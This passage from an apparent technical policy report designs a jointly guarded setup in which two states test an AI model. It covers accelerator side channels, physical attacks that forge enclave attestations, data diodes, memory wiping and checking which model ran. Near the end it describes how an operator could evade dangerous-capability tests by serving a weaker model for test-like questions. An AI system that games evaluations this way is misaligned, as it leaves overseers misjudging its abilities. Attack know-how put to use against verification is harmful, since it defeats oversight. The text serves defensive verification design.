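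Keeping the test code off the accelerator would not fully solve this. In the same experiments, a spy program could infer something about another customer's work on the main processor even when that customer was not using the accelerator. The serving code would be in the spy's position if it ran at the same time as the test code. Separate accelerators do not guarantee isolation either. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) reports a timing channel between accelerators that share a server's main memory.

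Running the two programs at different times removes the channels that need both to be active. The kernel must then clear whatever the first program left behind, including in circuits the manufacturer has not documented. Time protection offers a way to do this on a simple processor, but nobody has shown how to do it on a modern accelerator. For now, the states would have to switch the accelerators off and restart them between programs. They would still be relying on the manufacturer's description of what a restart clears.

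### Attacks on the enclaves themselves

NVIDIA presents enclaves as a way for companies to run their models on machines they do not control. In 2025, within a few weeks of one another, researchers published three attacks that let someone who holds such a machine defeat the protection cheaply. Each attack requires physical access to the server and a device attached to its memory.

| Attack | Products affected | Cost of equipment | Manufacturers' reply |
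|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 | Outside what the products protect against |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | About $1,000 | Outside what the product protects against |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and through them Nvidia's enclaves | Under $1,000 | Outside what the products protect against |

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, matters most for the two states because its attack affected recent, fully updated servers. The researchers extracted the keys that sign attestations on Intel machines, then ran AI programs without any protection while the machine passed Nvidia's checks. Earlier researchers had put the cost of the equipment for such attacks at about $170,000. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix, and Intel told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

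The manufacturers' case is reasonable for a company renting from a reputable cloud provider, which guards its buildings and would lose its business if it attacked its customers. Chuang and colleagues advise users to make sure they trust whoever runs the machine. State B cannot follow that advice. With this equipment, State A could send State B a valid attestation for a machine that was copying every question.

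Guarding the machine jointly, as arms inspectors do with their equipment, would make the physical attacks much harder, but it would not stop attacks that use only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that extracts the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan server processors derive their attestation keys. Milan dates from 2021, and newer processors may resist this attack. But the states would need to know that their machine had been safe since it left the factory, because anyone who had extracted the secret earlier could keep using it.

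Trask and colleagues accept that they must trust the manufacturer's unpublished firmware, partly because every customer receives the same version, so an operator cannot single out a victim. This is less reassuring for State B, because a manufacturer that answers to State A could sign a special version for one machine.

### One machine or two

The states could avoid most of the shared hardware by giving each program its own machine. State A would bring its AI server and State B an ordinary small computer, and the two governments would jointly secure the sealed room that holds both. Optical fibre would connect the machines through the same cross-domain guards as before.

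This arrangement keeps the diagram's boxes and arrows, but the room and the fibres replace much of the separation layer. All the accelerators would be on State A's side, so State B would not have to examine them for paths into its own program. A very large model could use as many accelerators as it needed. The questions would still reach State A's server, so the room would have to keep the server from passing them on.

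The release guard could follow Cankaya's method, which needs no processor that both states trust:

1. State A and State B each supply a guard, and each guard checks the result independently.
2. A splitter, made by fusing glass fibres together, gives each guard a copy of the other's output. The result goes out only if the two match.
3. A device belonging to State A receives the result and sends it on to State B at the agreed time. This removes anything that State B's equipment may have hidden in the timing or colour of the light.
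4. Another splitter lets State B's guard confirm that State A's device sent the result on unchanged.

Cankaya designed this for an inspector and a host, where only the host's secrets need protecting. In the enclave, State A also receives the result, so State B would need a matching device on State A's line. A guard could still leak one bit through a deliberate disagreement, so the states would have to limit how many disagreements they allow before investigating.

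One-way links for such a room need not be expensive. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) describes building them from ordinary parts.

| | One shared machine | Two machines in one room |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted paths between the programs | Caches, memory, processor time | Radio, heat, sound, power |
| What both states must examine | Processors, accelerators, firmware, kernel, guards | Fibres, splitters, guards, walls, power supply |
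| Evidence of which model ran | Attestation | Recomputing the model's earlier answers |
| Clearing up afterwards | Wipe or destroy one machine | Wipe or destroy both |

The last row is difficult because State A's server will have read all the questions, so it can't be returned to State A as it is. Cankaya describes wiping a machine's memory by filling it with random data, then checking the wipe by having the machine repeat randomly chosen parts, which it can do quickly only if the data occupies the memory. This would take tens of minutes for ordinary memory and hours for built-in drives, so State A could leave the drives out and load the model over a one-way link. Small amounts of memory in chips throughout the server might still escape the wipe, and a few kilobytes would hold several questions.

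The main weakness of the two-machine design is the difficulty of proving which model ran. State B cannot rely on a server that State A built to identify the model it is running. Cankaya suggests recording fingerprints of a data centre's traffic while the model is in normal use. State B could later choose some of the recorded requests at random and have the server in the room answer them again. If the server reproduces the recorded answers exactly, it is probably running the same model.

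If a fraction p of the recorded answers do not match, n random checks find at least one mismatch with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If 1% do not match, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding one. Repeating a run exactly requires records of the hardware, the software versions, how the model was spread across chips, and how many requests it handled at once.

But the server could hold two models, using the declared one for old requests and a weaker one for anything that looks like a test. State B can mix test questions in with old requests, but ordinary customers rarely ask the kind of question used to test for dangerous abilities. Attestation is better suited to this problem. Scher and Thiergart suggest using it to confirm that the code and weights under test are the same as those in normal use. A matching fingerprint would cover a hidden second model too, as long as exactly the same package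 ran in testing and in normal use.

The two kinds of evidence fail in different ways, so the states should use both. State A's server could run its model in an enclave inside the guarded room, where the three physical attacks would be difficult to carry out. State B would then have both attestation and the repeated answers as evidence of which model ran. A forged attestation alone would not let State A get the questions out of the room.
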